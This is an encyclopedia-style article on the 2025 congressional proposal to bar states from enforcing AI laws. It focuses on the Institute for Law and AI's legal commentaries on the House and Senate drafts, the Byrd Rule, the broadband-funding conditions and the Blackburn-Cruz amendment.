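# The Institute for Law and AI on the Proposed Federal Moratorium on State AI Laws

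## The 2025 moratorium and who analysed it

The AI moratorium was a proposal in the United States Congress to stop states from enforcing most of their laws on artificial intelligence. It was part of H.R. 1, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a tax and spending bill that Congress debated in 2025. The House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban in May. Republican senators then made the ban a condition of federal broadband grants and, near the end, cut it to five years. On 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the provision, and the rest of the bill became law.

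The moratorium's wording changed several times in seven weeks, so people arguing about it often had different drafts in mind. Three lawyers associated with the Institute for Law and AI (LawAI), Charlie Bullock, Mackenzie Arnold and Gabriel Weil, wrote four commentaries on the drafts as they came out.

### LawAI and the three authors

LawAI is a think tank that does legal research on AI and advises governments. It calls itself non-partisan. It began as the Legal Priorities Project, which Christoph Winter and Eric Martínez launched at Harvard Law School in 2019 to find out where legal research could do the most good. The group studied pandemic preparedness and the design of institutions, among other subjects, before it focused only on AI, according to LawAI's description of itself, *Practical legal analysis for AI policy*. Winter, now at the University of Cambridge, still directs it. One team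 covers US law and policy, another covers the European Union's AI Act, and a third works on longer-range ideas, such as AI agents designed to obey the law.

Donors fund LawAI, which spent $5.1 million in 2025 and had 28 staff by the end of that year, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). LawAI thanks foundations and individuals in the report but does not name them. The EA Forum's wiki entry *Institute for Law and AI* lists some early grants. By July 2022, the Future Fund had given the Legal Priorities Project nearly $1.2 million, the Survival and Flourishing Fund more than $260,000, and Effective Altruism Funds more than $130,000. All three gave heavily to work on threats to humanity's survival, including AI. Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on their giving, now recommends LawAI to donors.

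LawAI also drafts model bills and advises legislatures, including state legislatures, so it has a professional interest in states being able to pass AI laws. Its reading of a statute can still be right, and anyone can check it against the text. LawAI's associates also hold differing views. Its annual report lists Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas, one of the moratorium's most active academic defenders, as a research affiliate.

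Bullock was a senior research fellow at LawAI in 2025 and is now its Senior Policy Director for the United States. According to his LawAI staff profile, *Charlie Bullock*, he has a law degree from Yale and works on preemption, whistleblower protection and the powers of federal agencies. "I am an AI safety guy," Bullock (2026) wrote in *Congress Should Do Something*, explaining that he mostly studies serious risks to national security and public safety from advanced AI. In *AI Federalism*, Bullock (2025) argued that developing the most capable models is largely a matter of interstate commerce, and that in an ideal world the federal government would be the main regulator. But he thought the moratorium came too early and covered too much.

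Arnold directed LawAI's US policy work in 2025 and still does, as Managing Director of US Law & Policy. He clerked for a federal appeals judge and writes on administrative law, agency decision making and liability, according to LawAI's *Mackenzie Arnold*. Weil is an associate professor at Touro University Law Center and a non-resident senior fellow at LawAI. He studies how liability (making companies pay for the harm they cause) could reduce catastrophic risk from AI, according to LawAI's *Prof Gabriel Weil*. Most American liability law is state law, so a ban on state AI laws was directly relevant to his research.

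### Preemption, reconciliation and broadband grants

Preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law. A valid federal statute overrides conflicting state law, and Congress can also expressly forbid states to regulate a given area. It did so in the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, which reduced federal control over airlines' "rates, routes, or services" and barred states from regulating them instead. As Bullock pointed out, states kept almost all their other authority over aviation, from airport zoning to liability for damaged luggage. The moratorium would also have expressly preempted state law, but over a far larger area.

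An ordinary bill needs 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to end a filibuster, the tactic of prolonging debate to block a vote. Republicans held 53 seats. They passed H.R. 1 through budget reconciliation, a procedure created by the Congressional Budget Act of 1974 that limits debate on certain budget bills so that they can pass by a simple majority. Weil (2025) argued in *The House Reconciliation Bill’s AI Preemption Clearly Violates the Byrd Rule* that the moratorium on state AI laws almost certainly lacked the votes to pass any other way.

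The Byrd Rule is meant to stop senators from using reconciliation for non-budgetary business. Each provision of a reconciliation bill must change federal spending or revenue, and the change must not be "merely incidental" to some non-budgetary aim. The one exception is a provision that is a necessary term or condition of another that meets this requirement. Any senator may object to a provision on the floor. If the presiding officer agrees with the objection, it takes 60 votes to reverse that ruling.

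Most of these disputes are settled before the bill reaches the floor. The parliamentarian, the official who advises the Senate on its rules, hears both parties in advance, and the drafters normally remove whatever she finds extraneous. A majority could override her advice, but in practice the moratorium needed her clearance. Earlier in 2025 the Republican leader, John Thune, had called overruling her "totally akin to killing the filibuster", and Weil thought him unlikely to do it for an AI provision that few senators understood.

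The last piece is the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD), through which the Department of Commerce grants states $42.45 billion to extend high-speed internet service. An agency *obligates* grant money when it commits it to a recipient through a binding award, which can happen well before it pays anything out, and *deobligates* the money when it withdraws that commitment. Bullock and Arnold (2025) report in *The AI Moratorium* that Commerce had already obligated the $42.45 billion before the moratorium appeared, so states stood to lose money they were counting on.

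### From the House ban to the Senate vote

The ban first appeared in the part of the bill from the House Energy and Commerce Committee, which Brett Guthrie chaired. The committee approved it on 14 May by 29 votes to 24, along party lines, the National Law Review reported. Two days later the House Budget Committee voted against the whole bill, according to IAPP's *Proposed federal moratorium on US state-level AI regulation passes House committee*. The House still passed the bill on 22 May, by 215 votes to 214, as DLA Piper's *Ten-year moratorium on AI regulation proposed in US Congress* (2025) reported the same day.

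In the committee's version, section 43201(c) barred states and local governments for ten years from enforcing "any law or regulation regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. Before the floor vote, the drafters changed this to cover laws "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" such systems when they had "entered into interstate commerce" (final House text, quoted in Goodman (2025), *House Moratorium on State AI Laws is Over-Broad, Unproductive, and Likely Unconstitutional*). They also exempted state laws that carry criminal penalties. A committee spokesperson attributed the changes to talks with consumer protection groups and said they would help states act against child sexual abuse material (IAPP, *Proposed moratorium on state-level AI regulation heads to US Senate*). Lawyers disagreed from the start about how much state law the final text covered.

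The House ban was unconditional. States would have lost the power to enforce the laws in question, with no offer to accept or refuse and no funds at stake. The only related funding was a $500 million appropriation for the Department of Commerce to modernise its own AI and information technology, so the ban looked very much like a regulatory measure in a budget bill.

On 5 June the Senate Commerce Committee released a different version, which kept the ten-year term but would withhold federal broadband subsidies from states that regulated AI, as the advocacy group ARI (2025) explained in a comparison of the two texts. The Senate text also dropped the exemption for criminal laws. A condition on grants is much easier to justify as a budget measure than a bare prohibition, and later in June the parliamentarian cleared a version that used such a condition.

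The version the parliamentarian cleared added $500 million to BEAD, separate from the House's $500 million for Commerce's computers. States that took a share would have to refrain from enforcing their AI laws, and Commerce could deobligate the grants of a state that broke the condition. The parliamentarian then reopened her review. In *Two Byrd Rule Problems With the AI Moratorium*, a memo of 26 June, Arnold and Bullock (2025) suggested that she might already have noticed one defect, namely that the condition applied to the old $42.45 billion as well as the new money. According to MultiState's *Congressional AI Moratorium Faces Legislative Hurdles as States Push Back*, senators revised the text to limit its effect on broadband funding, but the dispute over the larger sum continued. The parliamentarian cleared the provision a second time, by which point its sponsors were calling it a "temporary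 pause".

Republican senators Ted Cruz of Texas, the provision's main backer in the Senate, and Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, one of its leading critics, negotiated the last rewrite. Blackburn wanted to protect state laws against child sexual abuse material and laws that protect recording artists, such as Tennessee's ELVIS Act. The amendment of 29 June halved the moratorium's term to five years. It also let states keep enforcing several kinds of law, including those on deceptive business practices, children's online safety and the use of a person's name or likeness, provided they did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. The moratorium still applied to any state that claimed part of the new $500 million, according to eWeek's *Trump's 'Big, Beautiful Bill' Might Only Prevent State AI Laws*.

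Supporters presented the list of protected laws as a clarification. The R Street Institute's *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward* argued that the moratorium had always exempted such laws. But a coalition of more than 130 organisations said the new burden test put those laws in danger, in a statement included in the Senate Commerce Committee's *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment*. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, filed an amendment to strike the whole provision. On 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it, so at least one of the two senators behind the compromise must have voted for removal, two days after the compromise was made.

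| Date (2025) | Text | Duration | What triggers the ban | Penalty for a state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May | House bill, section 43201(c) | 10 years | Nothing; it binds every state | No loss of funds; the state cannot enforce its law |
| 5 June | Senate Commerce Committee draft | 10 years | Taking federal broadband money | Loss of broadband money |
| June | Senate draft with new BEAD funding | 10 years | Taking any of the new $500 million | Deobligation of BEAD grants; the amount at risk is in dispute |
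| 29 June | Blackburn-Cruz amendment | 5 years | Taking any of the new $500 million | As in the previous draft |
| 1 July | Senate removes the provision, 99–1 | – | – | – |

### The four commentaries

Each LawAI commentary dealt with the draft that was live when its authors wrote it:

- **30 May, on the House text.** Could a reconciliation bill carry the ban at all? Weil, writing first for the legal publication *Lawfare*, answered that it clearly could not.
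- **June, after the parliamentarian's first clearance.** Did the Senate version put the old broadband money at risk, and could private companies enforce the ban in court? Bullock and Arnold answered yes to the first question and "probably" to the second.
- **26 June, before the second clearance.** Did those two features break the Byrd Rule? Arnold and Bullock thought that both did and that amendments could fix both. They had written the memo for private use and published it later.
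- **29 June, at 9:55 in the evening.** Would the compromise protect the laws Blackburn cared about? Probably not, concluded Arnold and Bullock (2025), in *The AI Moratorium*, a second commentary under that main title.

Some other lawyers disagreed. In *Federal AI Moratorium Dies on the Vine* (2025), the law firm Goodwin interpreted the revised language as putting only the new $500 million at stake. Because the provision never became law, no court has ruled on which reading is correct. LawAI says its commentaries were read in Congress. By its account, its staff briefed congressional aides, its memos circulated widely, and in June it became a "go-to advisor" on questions from BEAD funding to parliamentary procedure. It is impossible to tell from the 99–1 result whether any of this changed a vote.

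### The case for and against

The main argument for the moratorium was that fifty states were about to write fifty sets of rules. In the first months of 2025, legislators had introduced hundreds of AI bills, on everything from automated medical diagnosis to children's access to chatbots. The Reason Foundation's *Congress attempts to standardize AI rules, but legal challenges remain* (2025) warned that companies could face contradictory requirements. Frazier and Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who also wrote a guide for the public, *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* (2025), thought such a patchwork could lose the United States its lead in AI development. The main argument against the moratorium was that Congress had no federal rules to replace the state ones. Weil's *The Case for AI Liability* (2025) said the result would be a "regulatory vacuum". Most supporters replied that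 a federal framework would come later, but Bullock expected the ban to make one less likely, because Congress would have given away in advance what it could have traded for federal rules. He also thought the patchwork was overstated, since most state AI bills fail and the great majority of those that pass put no real burden on developers. He did grant that bad early rules can be hard to undo, and that this is a reason for Congress to act before the damage shows.

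## Which state laws the moratorium would have blocked

The ban on state laws "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI would have covered a great deal of technology, including ordinary credit scoring, because the definitions in the U.S. House of Representatives' *HR 1* are broad. An AI system is any data system, hardware, tool or utility that runs even partly on AI. An automated decision system is any computational process, built on machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI, that produces a score, classification or recommendation to influence or replace a human decision.

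The bill did not define "regulating", and lawyers read the word in two ways. Hendrix (2025) collected comments from both camps in *Expert Perspectives on 10-Year Moratorium on Enforcement of US State AI Laws*. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, who supported the moratorium, thought the test was simply whether a law singles out AI. Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union replied that regulating something means controlling it by rules, whether or not the rules mention it. A speed limit regulates scooters even though it applies to every vehicle. On Venzke's reading, the moratorium would have blocked states from applying privacy, consumer protection and negligence laws to AI companies unless an exception covered those laws.

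Frazier and Thierer left the question open in their guide. They noted that courts often presume Congress did not mean to displace states' traditional powers unless it clearly said so, which would favour Chilson's reading. But they added that lawyers dispute whether this presumption applies when a statute expressly preempts state law, as the moratorium did.

The phrase "entered into interstate commerce" excluded some laws from the ban. In *Federal Preemption of AI Regulation*, Haykel (2025) reviewed enacted state laws one by one for the advocacy group ARI. Haykel thought the ban would probably spare California's rules for its own agencies' use of generative AI and a New Hampshire law that bars state agencies from using AI to manipulate or surveil the public, because neither seemed to regulate AI in interstate commerce.

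### The exceptions in the House text

Under the House text, states could still enforce a law that:

- has the primary purpose and effect of removing legal obstacles to AI or streamlining procedures to help its adoption;
- imposes no substantive requirement on AI, such as a design standard or civil liability, unless the requirement comes from federal law, or from a "generally applicable law" that treats comparable non-AI systems in the same manner; **and**
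- charges no fee or bond, unless it is reasonable, based on cost and the same for comparable non-AI systems.

A separate exception, introduced by "or", protected any provision to the extent that breaking it carried a criminal penalty.

Commentators disagreed about whether this exempted generally applicable laws. Weil wrote that neither the committee's version nor the one the House passed appeared to do so. In *US House committee seeks moratorium on state AI rules*, an analysis for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, Zweifel-Keegan wrote that the committee version seemed designed to spare any technology-neutral law, including civil rights and consumer protection laws that treat a harm the same whether or not AI caused it. Frazier and Thierer also treated each exception as sufficient by itself.

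Venzke explained the objection in more detail than Weil. In ordinary English, "and" means that a law must satisfy all three conditions. A civil rights statute can easily meet the second and third, but it fails the first because its primary purpose is not to help companies deploy AI, so the state could not enforce it. Venzke added that the House had revised other parts of the provision but kept the "and", which made it harder to dismiss as a drafting mistake.

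Venzke is right about the grammar, but if a law must meet all three conditions, the clause on generally applicable laws has almost no effect, because hardly any general law exists mainly to promote AI. Treating each condition as sufficient is worse, because any law that charged no fee would then meet the third condition and be exempt, even if it targeted AI, which would leave little of the ban. The drafters probably meant to exempt laws that either promote AI or are generally applicable, as long as they charge only fair fees. A court might have reached that result, but it would have had to rearrange the text.

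The Senate draft of 5 June, which TCAI's *New version of 10-year state AI law ban tied to broadband funding* (2025) reprints in full, kept the problematic "and". The drafters seem to have fixed this by the end of June. Bullock and Arnold say the 29 June version had two separate routes to exemption, one for laws that promote AI and one for generally applicable laws, with the fee rule applying to both. Weil's criticism of the House text was therefore fair, but it does not apply to the last Senate draft.

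The House text would have left a gap even if its exemption had worked. Its test was whether a law treated AI in the same manner as other systems with "comparable functions", but Justin Brookman of Consumer Reports pointed out in Hendrix's collection that some uses of AI have no real equivalent. Realistic deepfakes are one example. The Senate draft kept this comparison only for fees and otherwise referred to "a generally applicable law, such as a body of common law", which made the meaning of "generally applicable" even more important.

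### What "generally applicable" means

Bullock (2025), in *AI Preemption and "Generally Applicable" Laws*, found that the only settled point about the phrase "generally applicable" is that it is supposed to describe a law that does not single out AI. It is unclear whether the phrase covers laws that never mention AI but that legislators plainly passed because of it, or older laws written without AI in mind that happen to burden AI more than other technologies. Courts have interpreted the phrase in other preemption disputes, but LawAI's researchers found no case that clarifies much about how it would apply to AI. Bullock expected courts to disagree and thought a clear answer might take years.

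The moratorium would most clearly have blocked laws on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems. California's SB 53 imposes duties specifically on AI companies, so Bullock thought a court would probably not consider it generally applicable. Supporters of the moratorium wanted such laws blocked. Frazier and Thierer gave New York's RAISE Act, then still a bill, as an example of what the ban was meant to stop.

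Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024 is harder to classify. It makes a person liable for publishing someone's voice or likeness while knowing that the use is unauthorised, and for distributing "an algorithm, software, tool, or other technology" whose primary purpose or function is producing such copies, according to the Tennessee General Assembly's *HB2091*. Neither rule requires AI, and because the Act protects a person's "actual or simulated" voice, it arguably covers a recording by a skilled human mimic. But Tennessee passed it because AI had made voice cloning cheap and convincing, so it clearly raises Bullock's first open question. A court might have blocked the rule on tools but kept the rule on publishing.

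Violating the ELVIS Act is also a misdemeanor (Holland & Knight, 2024), so the House text's exception for criminal penalties might have exempted at least part of it. It is less clear whether musicians could still have brought civil suits, because the exception applied only "to the extent" that a violation carried a criminal penalty. The Senate draft dropped that exception, so the Act's survival would have depended on whether it was generally applicable.

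The Texas Data Privacy and Security Act, a general privacy law, raises Bullock's second question. It lets people see, correct and delete the data companies hold about them, whatever technology the companies use. It also lets them opt out of "profiling" (solely automated processing that predicts things about a person) when the results are used in decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. Haykel called the law a grey area because it does not target AI but appears to regulate it in practice.

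Steve Elkins, the legislator who wrote Minnesota's privacy law, told IAPP that the moratorium would probably block the law's profiling provisions, even though they don't contain the words "artificial intelligence". Collin Walke, who had led efforts to pass a privacy law in Oklahoma, disagreed, mostly for practical reasons. Walke argued that so many states had such laws that the legal fight would be enormous, and that most companies already knew how to comply with them.

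The two sides disagreed less about privacy laws than the public argument suggested. Frazier and Thierer accepted that the ban could block an AI-specific provision while leaving the rest of a privacy law in force. Senator Cantwell's staff, who opposed the moratorium, largely agreed in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing*. They counted 17 states with a right to opt out of profiling and expected the ban to block those provisions, but not whole privacy laws.

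A state could easily have misjudged how to write a law that the moratorium wouldn't block, as Frazier and Thierer did in their advice to states. They suggested that a state worried about AI discrimination in lending should avoid mentioning AI and strengthen its anti-discrimination law for "all automated decision-making systems used in lending". But the moratorium covered automated decision systems as well as AI. A law written that way would apply to software and not to human loan officers, so a lender could argue that it singled out the systems the moratorium protected.

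### The Blackburn amendment and the ELVIS Act

The amendment of 29 June was meant to remove the doubt by presenting its list of protected laws as examples of generally applicable ones. The list included laws on deceptive practices and on a person's voice or likeness, and ended with "a body of common law". The burden test followed as a qualifier, requiring the laws to address AI "without undue or disproportionate burden" in order to achieve their broader purposes.

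If the qualifier applied only to common law, the last item in the list, the moratorium would not have blocked the ELVIS Act. If it applied to the whole list, even the laws the amendment named had to pass the burden test. Bullock and Arnold thought the second reading much more likely. A comma separated the qualifier from the list, which suggests that it modifies everything before the comma. Common law is also general by nature, so it would be strange to test it for disproportionate burdens on AI while exempting statutes, which are far more likely to impose them.

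The comma argument is weaker than the argument about common law, which does not depend on punctuation. Bullock and Arnold themselves say that trailing qualifiers always give courts trouble, and the copy of the clause that Cantwell's office circulated does not have the comma.

If the burden test did apply to the whole list, the ELVIS Act would have been at risk of being blocked. Bullock and Arnold argued that the Act almost exclusively targets AI systems and what they produce, so AI companies would bear nearly all of its effects. On its face, the test required a law to avoid both undue and disproportionate burdens, so Tennessee would have had to show both that the Act's burden was justified and that it did not fall mainly on AI. Bullock and Arnold concluded that the amendment would most likely fail to protect the laws Blackburn cared about. At a minimum, they expected lawsuits, because they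 thought companies could probably enforce the ban in court themselves.

The new test could also have weakened protection for laws that were not on the list. Under the previous draft, a facial recognition or data protection law might have qualified for an exemption simply because it was generally applicable. Under the new test, it could have lost that exemption if it burdened AI more than other technology. Cantwell's staff went further and warned about robocall laws, which treat machines differently from human callers. Some of these laws are decades old, such as Arkansas's restrictions on automatic telemarketing diallers, which date from 1981. Cantwell's staff also claimed that states and parents would have to prove that a law was not too burdensome, but the clause they quoted does not specify who would have to prove it.

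The provision's sponsors read it very differently. Shortly before the amendment, Cruz's staff said in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support* that the text "explicitly preserves" state authority over rights of publicity and likeness and would not touch technology-neutral laws on privacy or children's safety. The R Street Institute saw the amendment as only a clarification and predicted the opposite problem, that states would stretch the words "generally applicable" to pass AI rules under another name.

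A judge would start with the text, which favours Bullock and Arnold's reading, although the sponsors' statements are good evidence of what they wanted. The sponsors' best argument is that Congress would not list laws protecting a person's voice and then remove that protection in the same sentence. But the list would still have had a purpose on Bullock and Arnold's reading, because most states' older right-of-publicity laws, which stop advertisers from using a celebrity's face without permission, would easily pass the burden test. The ELVIS Act is unusual because its main target is voice cloning.

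Blackburn first welcomed the deal, saying in a statement quoted by Axios (2025) that it would exempt state laws protecting "kids, creators, and other vulnerable individuals". The senator soon withdrew support, saying in a second statement, which Axios (2025) published on 1 July, that the language was "not acceptable to those who need these protections the most". Blackburn argued that Congress should pass its own laws on children's safety and online privacy before it blocked the states from acting.

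### Bullock's case against dividing authority in advance

Bullock concluded from the episode that, as a rule of thumb, Congress should expressly preempt state laws only once it has "a decent idea of what exactly is being preempted". He made this argument in *AI Federalism*, which *Lawfare* first published on 24 November 2025, four days after congressional Republicans began trying to add a new preemption provision to the annual defence bill.

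Bullock does not object to preemption, even when it leaves an area unregulated, as the Airline Deregulation Act did for fares and routes. But when Congress passed that act in 1978, governments had been regulating air travel for decades, and Congress knew which rules it wanted to remove. A ban on every state law "regulating airplanes" would have been unthinkable. Bullock found preemption anywhere near as broad as the moratorium only where detailed federal regulation replaced state laws, as with medical devices.

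American homes began to get electric power in the 1880s. Generators had to be within a few miles of their customers, and cities did most of the regulating. States began to take over in 1907. Alternating current let power travel much farther, so electricity became an interstate business, and courts struck down state rules on sales across state lines. Congress responded in 1935 with the Federal Power Act, which gave a federal agency authority over interstate transmission and wholesale sales and left retail sales to the states. States and cities still license electricians and decide how deep to bury power lines. Bullock argues that if Congress had banned state regulation of electricity in the early years, the federal government would have had to do those jobs itself.

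Bullock thinks no one could have worked out this division of labour in advance. The usual principle is that the federal government handles interstate commerce and the states protect local health and safety, but many problems involve both. Airport noise is one, because airlines fly between states but the noise disturbs people who live near the runway. A few years after the first aeroplane flew, nobody could have said who should regulate airport noise, because modern airports did not exist. Bullock says railways, nuclear power, telecommunications and the internet followed the same pattern, with authority shifting back and forth as the technology changed. A long ban would stop that process and deprive Congress of evidence about which state rules work.

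Bullock makes four recommendations:

1. **Match preemption to the federal policy that comes with it.** If Congress requires frontier developers to be transparent and protects whistleblowers, it should displace state laws on those two subjects. It should not use the same bill to displace state laws on self-driving cars.
2. **Preempt fairly narrow kinds of law that Congress already understands.**
3. **Leave an area unregulated only by deliberate choice.** Supporters of the moratorium who promised federal rules later had not actually decided that no rules were needed.
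4. **Keep the process going.** Preemption should be short enough for Congress to revisit it as AI changes.

The history is a persuasive warning against a broad ten-year ban, but it does not prove Bullock's claim that gradual adjustment is "the only sensible approach". Electricity took about 80 years to reach nearly every American home, which gave courts and legislatures plenty of time to correct mistakes. AI is spreading much faster, which supports both sides' arguments. Predictions about which rules it needs go out of date sooner, but a bad state law can also do more damage before Congress fixes it.

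In *1,000 AI Bills*, Frazier and Thierer (2025) argued for acting early. They wrote that if several states copied the RAISE Act as it then stood, developers would need different auditors in different states, each measuring different things. Large companies could absorb these costs more easily than startups. Because many leading developers work in California, that state's rules could in effect govern the whole country. Frazier and Thierer feared that some of the consequences would be irreversible.

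The moratorium's proponents preferred a national standard that expressly displaced conflicting state rules, and offered a temporary moratorium, or "learning period", in case Congress could not agree on one quickly. Their best precedent is the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, which barred states from putting new taxes on internet access, at first for three years, while online commerce was still young. It shows that Congress can usefully step in early, and Bullock also cites it as an example of preemption done well. But it covered only a few kinds of tax, so it is much weaker support for a ban on nearly every state law that regulates AI.

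Bullock concedes to this side that bad early rules could stick, and that Congress is so polarised that passing many narrow preemption laws may be harder now than it was in the twentieth century. Waiting also means that some misguided state laws will take effect. Bullock argues that those laws would strengthen the case for preempting them, and Colorado's AI Act had already built support for federal preemption before it took effect. Startups would still have to comply with such laws in the meantime, but Bullock regards the harm from overregulation as still speculative, like the catastrophic harms that worry AI safety researchers.

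The main disagreement is over what states should be allowed to do before Congress settles on a federal policy. Frazier and Thierer would make them wait, while Bullock would let them act because he thinks Congress needs their experience to write a good policy.

A proposal by the AI policy writer Dean Ball falls between the two, and Bullock thought it struck roughly the right balance. Ball would create federal transparency rules slightly stronger than the existing state ones. In return, Congress would preempt state laws on algorithmic pricing, algorithmic discrimination, disclosure mandates and "mental health" for three years. Bullock wanted the last category narrowed to AI that provides therapy or treatment. Bullock also suspected that even three years might be too long, since OpenAI had not yet released ChatGPT three years before *AI Federalism* appeared, and suggested two years instead.

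## Broadband money, private lawsuits and the Senate's budget rule

The Senate drafts applied the ban only to states that took broadband money, so its reach depended on which money counted. In the last week of June 2025, senators and lawyers argued over whether the condition covered only a new $500 million or the whole BEAD program.

### How the funding condition worked

The Senate drafts would have added the moratorium to the statute that created BEAD. Subsection (q) would have barred a state from enforcing its AI laws if Commerce obligated BEAD money to it after the bill became law. Subsection (p) would have barred Commerce from obligating money to a state that was breaking the ban. Subsection (g), the existing rule on taking back grants, would have let Commerce deobligate the grants of a state that broke the ban.

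Commerce had already obligated the original $42.45 billion, so (p) and (q) seemed not to affect it. But (g) covered "grant funds awarded" to a state, regardless of when Congress had provided them. Bullock and Arnold found two ways a state could lose money from the original funding as a result.

In one scenario, a state accepts some of the new $500 million and later enforces a law that the ban covers, perhaps by mistake. Commerce could then withdraw the state's whole BEAD grant, including the old money. In the other scenario, a state refuses the new money, but Commerce withdraws its old grant for a different reason, such as poor performance or wasteful spending. Awarding that money again would be a new obligation, so the state would have to accept the ban to get its grant back.

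A re-award was plausible because Commerce was already reworking BEAD. On 9 June it had issued new rules that required every state to revise its spending plans. Weiner (2025), in *Senate May Force States to Choose Between AI Oversight and Universal Broadband*, wrote that these rules showed the agency believed it could amend existing awards midway. Weiner had been chief counsel of the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, the part of Commerce that runs BEAD.

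A state would also have had trouble fighting Commerce in court. Bullock (2025) explained in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order* that Commerce's BEAD decisions are exempt from the Administrative Procedure Act, the usual basis for challenging a federal agency. A state suing under the BEAD statute itself essentially has to show corruption, fraud or misconduct. If Commerce had adopted a doubtful reading of the moratorium, states could therefore have lost money for years.

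### What New York would have risked

New York's BEAD award, for example, is $664.6 million, or about 1.6% of the original $42.45 billion. If Commerce had divided the new $500 million in the same proportions as the old money, New York's share would have been about $7.8 million. By accepting it, the state would have put the whole $664.6 million at risk, or roughly $85 of old money for each new dollar.

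The ratio would have been the same for every state if the shares were proportional. In practice it would have been slightly worse, because the drafts reserved $25 million of the new money for Commerce to negotiate bulk discounts on AI infrastructure. Excluding that $25 million, New York's share falls to about $7.4 million and the ratio rises to about 89 to 1.

A state that cared about its AI laws would have had good reason to turn the money down, and the richest states could have done so most easily. Cochrane and Fitzhenry (2025), who both worked at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, made this argument in *Senate's Rebranded AI Moratorium Is Fatally Flawed*. They relied on Bullock and Arnold's reading of the text for both ways a state could lose existing funding. They pointed out that New York's annual budget is about $254 billion and California's about $327 billion, so either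 state could give up its entire BEAD award and keep enforcing its laws, while smaller conservative states with large rural populations could not.

Cochrane and Fitzhenry called it "a laudable goal" to stop California and New York from setting AI rules for the whole country, but they objected that the moratorium would bind almost everyone else instead. This was probably the most damaging criticism of the Senate version, since it applied even if one agreed with the moratorium's aims.

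They also doubted that a state's consent would be voluntary if Commerce could withdraw money it had already promised and then attach new terms. The Supreme Court rejected a similar threat in 2012, when Congress tried to make states expand Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes, by putting their existing Medicaid funds at risk. Those funds made up more than a tenth of a typical state's budget. New York's BEAD award is only about 0.3% of one year's budget, so a constitutional challenge by New York would have been much harder to win.

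### The dispute between Cruz and Cantwell

Cruz insisted that the old money was safe. On 25 June the Commerce Committee, which he chairs, published the draft that the parliamentarian had cleared. It said that a state would have to pause its AI laws only if it chose to take some of the new $500 million, and that a state that declined would have no obligations. Cruz's office told a reporter that the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates what bills will cost, had confirmed this, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz Revises AI Moratorium, Claims it Doesn't Target BEAD Funding* (2025).

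Cantwell answered the same day that the draft put the full $42 billion at stake. In that version, subsections (p) and (q) applied to money made available under "this section", which meant the entire BEAD statute. Cantwell's *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding* used Utah as an example. Commerce had obligated $317 million to Utah, but Utah had not yet committed any of it to the companies that would build the networks. Subsection (p) also covered money "obligated for expenditures of" a subgrantee, a company that receives part of a state's grant. Cantwell therefore argued that Utah could not pay its builders until it certified compliance with the ban, even if it never asked for new money. Utah already had a law requiring businesses to disclose when customers are dealing with generative AI.

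Cantwell's reading went further than LawAI's. Bullock and Arnold accepted that (p) and (q) applied only to money that Commerce obligated after the bill passed, and they saw the danger in (g). Cantwell also counted a state's later contracts with broadband companies as new obligations. Her reading is strained, because "obligate" normally describes what the federal agency does. But the reference to subgrantees is hard to explain otherwise, since Commerce awards BEAD money to states, which then choose the companies.

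Weiner argued against Cruz that if the drafters had wanted to cover only the new $500 million, they could have referred to the paragraph that provided it. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had also posted that the bill would create "a single national standard for AI" and end "the chaos of 50 different state laws", which an optional grant programme could do only if every state joined.

Cruz's side had the stronger argument about what (p) and (q) were for, since limiting them to obligations made after enactment would have been odd if they were meant to catch everything. But the reply from Cruz's office did not address (g), and a CBO estimate does not bind Commerce or a court. Bullock and Arnold's reading, that (g) covered the old money, was the most convincing. They wrote in their published commentary that it did so "clearly and unambiguously", but in their memo of 26 June they called this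 the most likely outcome in court, though "not 100% certain".

### What the parliamentarian required on 27 June

This dispute led the parliamentarian to reopen her review. By 26 June she had told Cruz that the provision might break the rules and advised a rewrite, according to a Bloomberg report cited in the Center for American Progress's *The Senate's AI Pause May Take Billions in State Broadband Funds Hostage* (2025). On 27 June Senate Democrats announced her decision that the provision could stay "as long as the conditions only apply to the new $500 million", in a release quoted in Axios' *Senate parliamentarian approves revised state AI pause*.

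A new draft came out the same day, and the Blackburn amendment followed on 29 June. The amendment's full text is in the U.S. Senate's *Support for Artificial Intelligence Under the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment Program*. It differs from the draft of 25 June in the following ways:

| Subsection | 25 June draft | 29 June amendment |
|---|---|---|
| (p), limit on new awards | Covers BEAD money in general | Covers only the new $500 million |
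| (q), the ban | Binds a state that receives any BEAD obligation after enactment | Binds only a state that receives some of the new $500 million |
| (g), the penalty | Commerce may withdraw "grant funds awarded" to a state that breaks the ban | The same, but only if the state received some of the new money |
| (j), reports to Commerce | Every state must certify that it complies | Only a state that received new money must certify |

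The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank that had shared Cantwell's concerns, thought the 27 June draft fixed nearly every problem it had raised about existing BEAD funding. It still worried that because the new appropriation came "in addition to any amounts otherwise appropriated to the Program", the moratorium's conditions might again apply to the rest of BEAD's money. That seems unlikely, since the phrase only makes clear that the $500 million is extra.

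LawAI was less satisfied. On 29 June Bullock and Arnold wrote that the updated text had not addressed the issues in their earlier commentaries, and a note on the published memo repeated this the next day. They were right about a state that took new money and then broke the ban. Subsection (g) still let Commerce withdraw "grant funds awarded" to that state. That phrase covered old grants as well as new ones, because it also governed withdrawals for waste and fraud, where it must include old grants.

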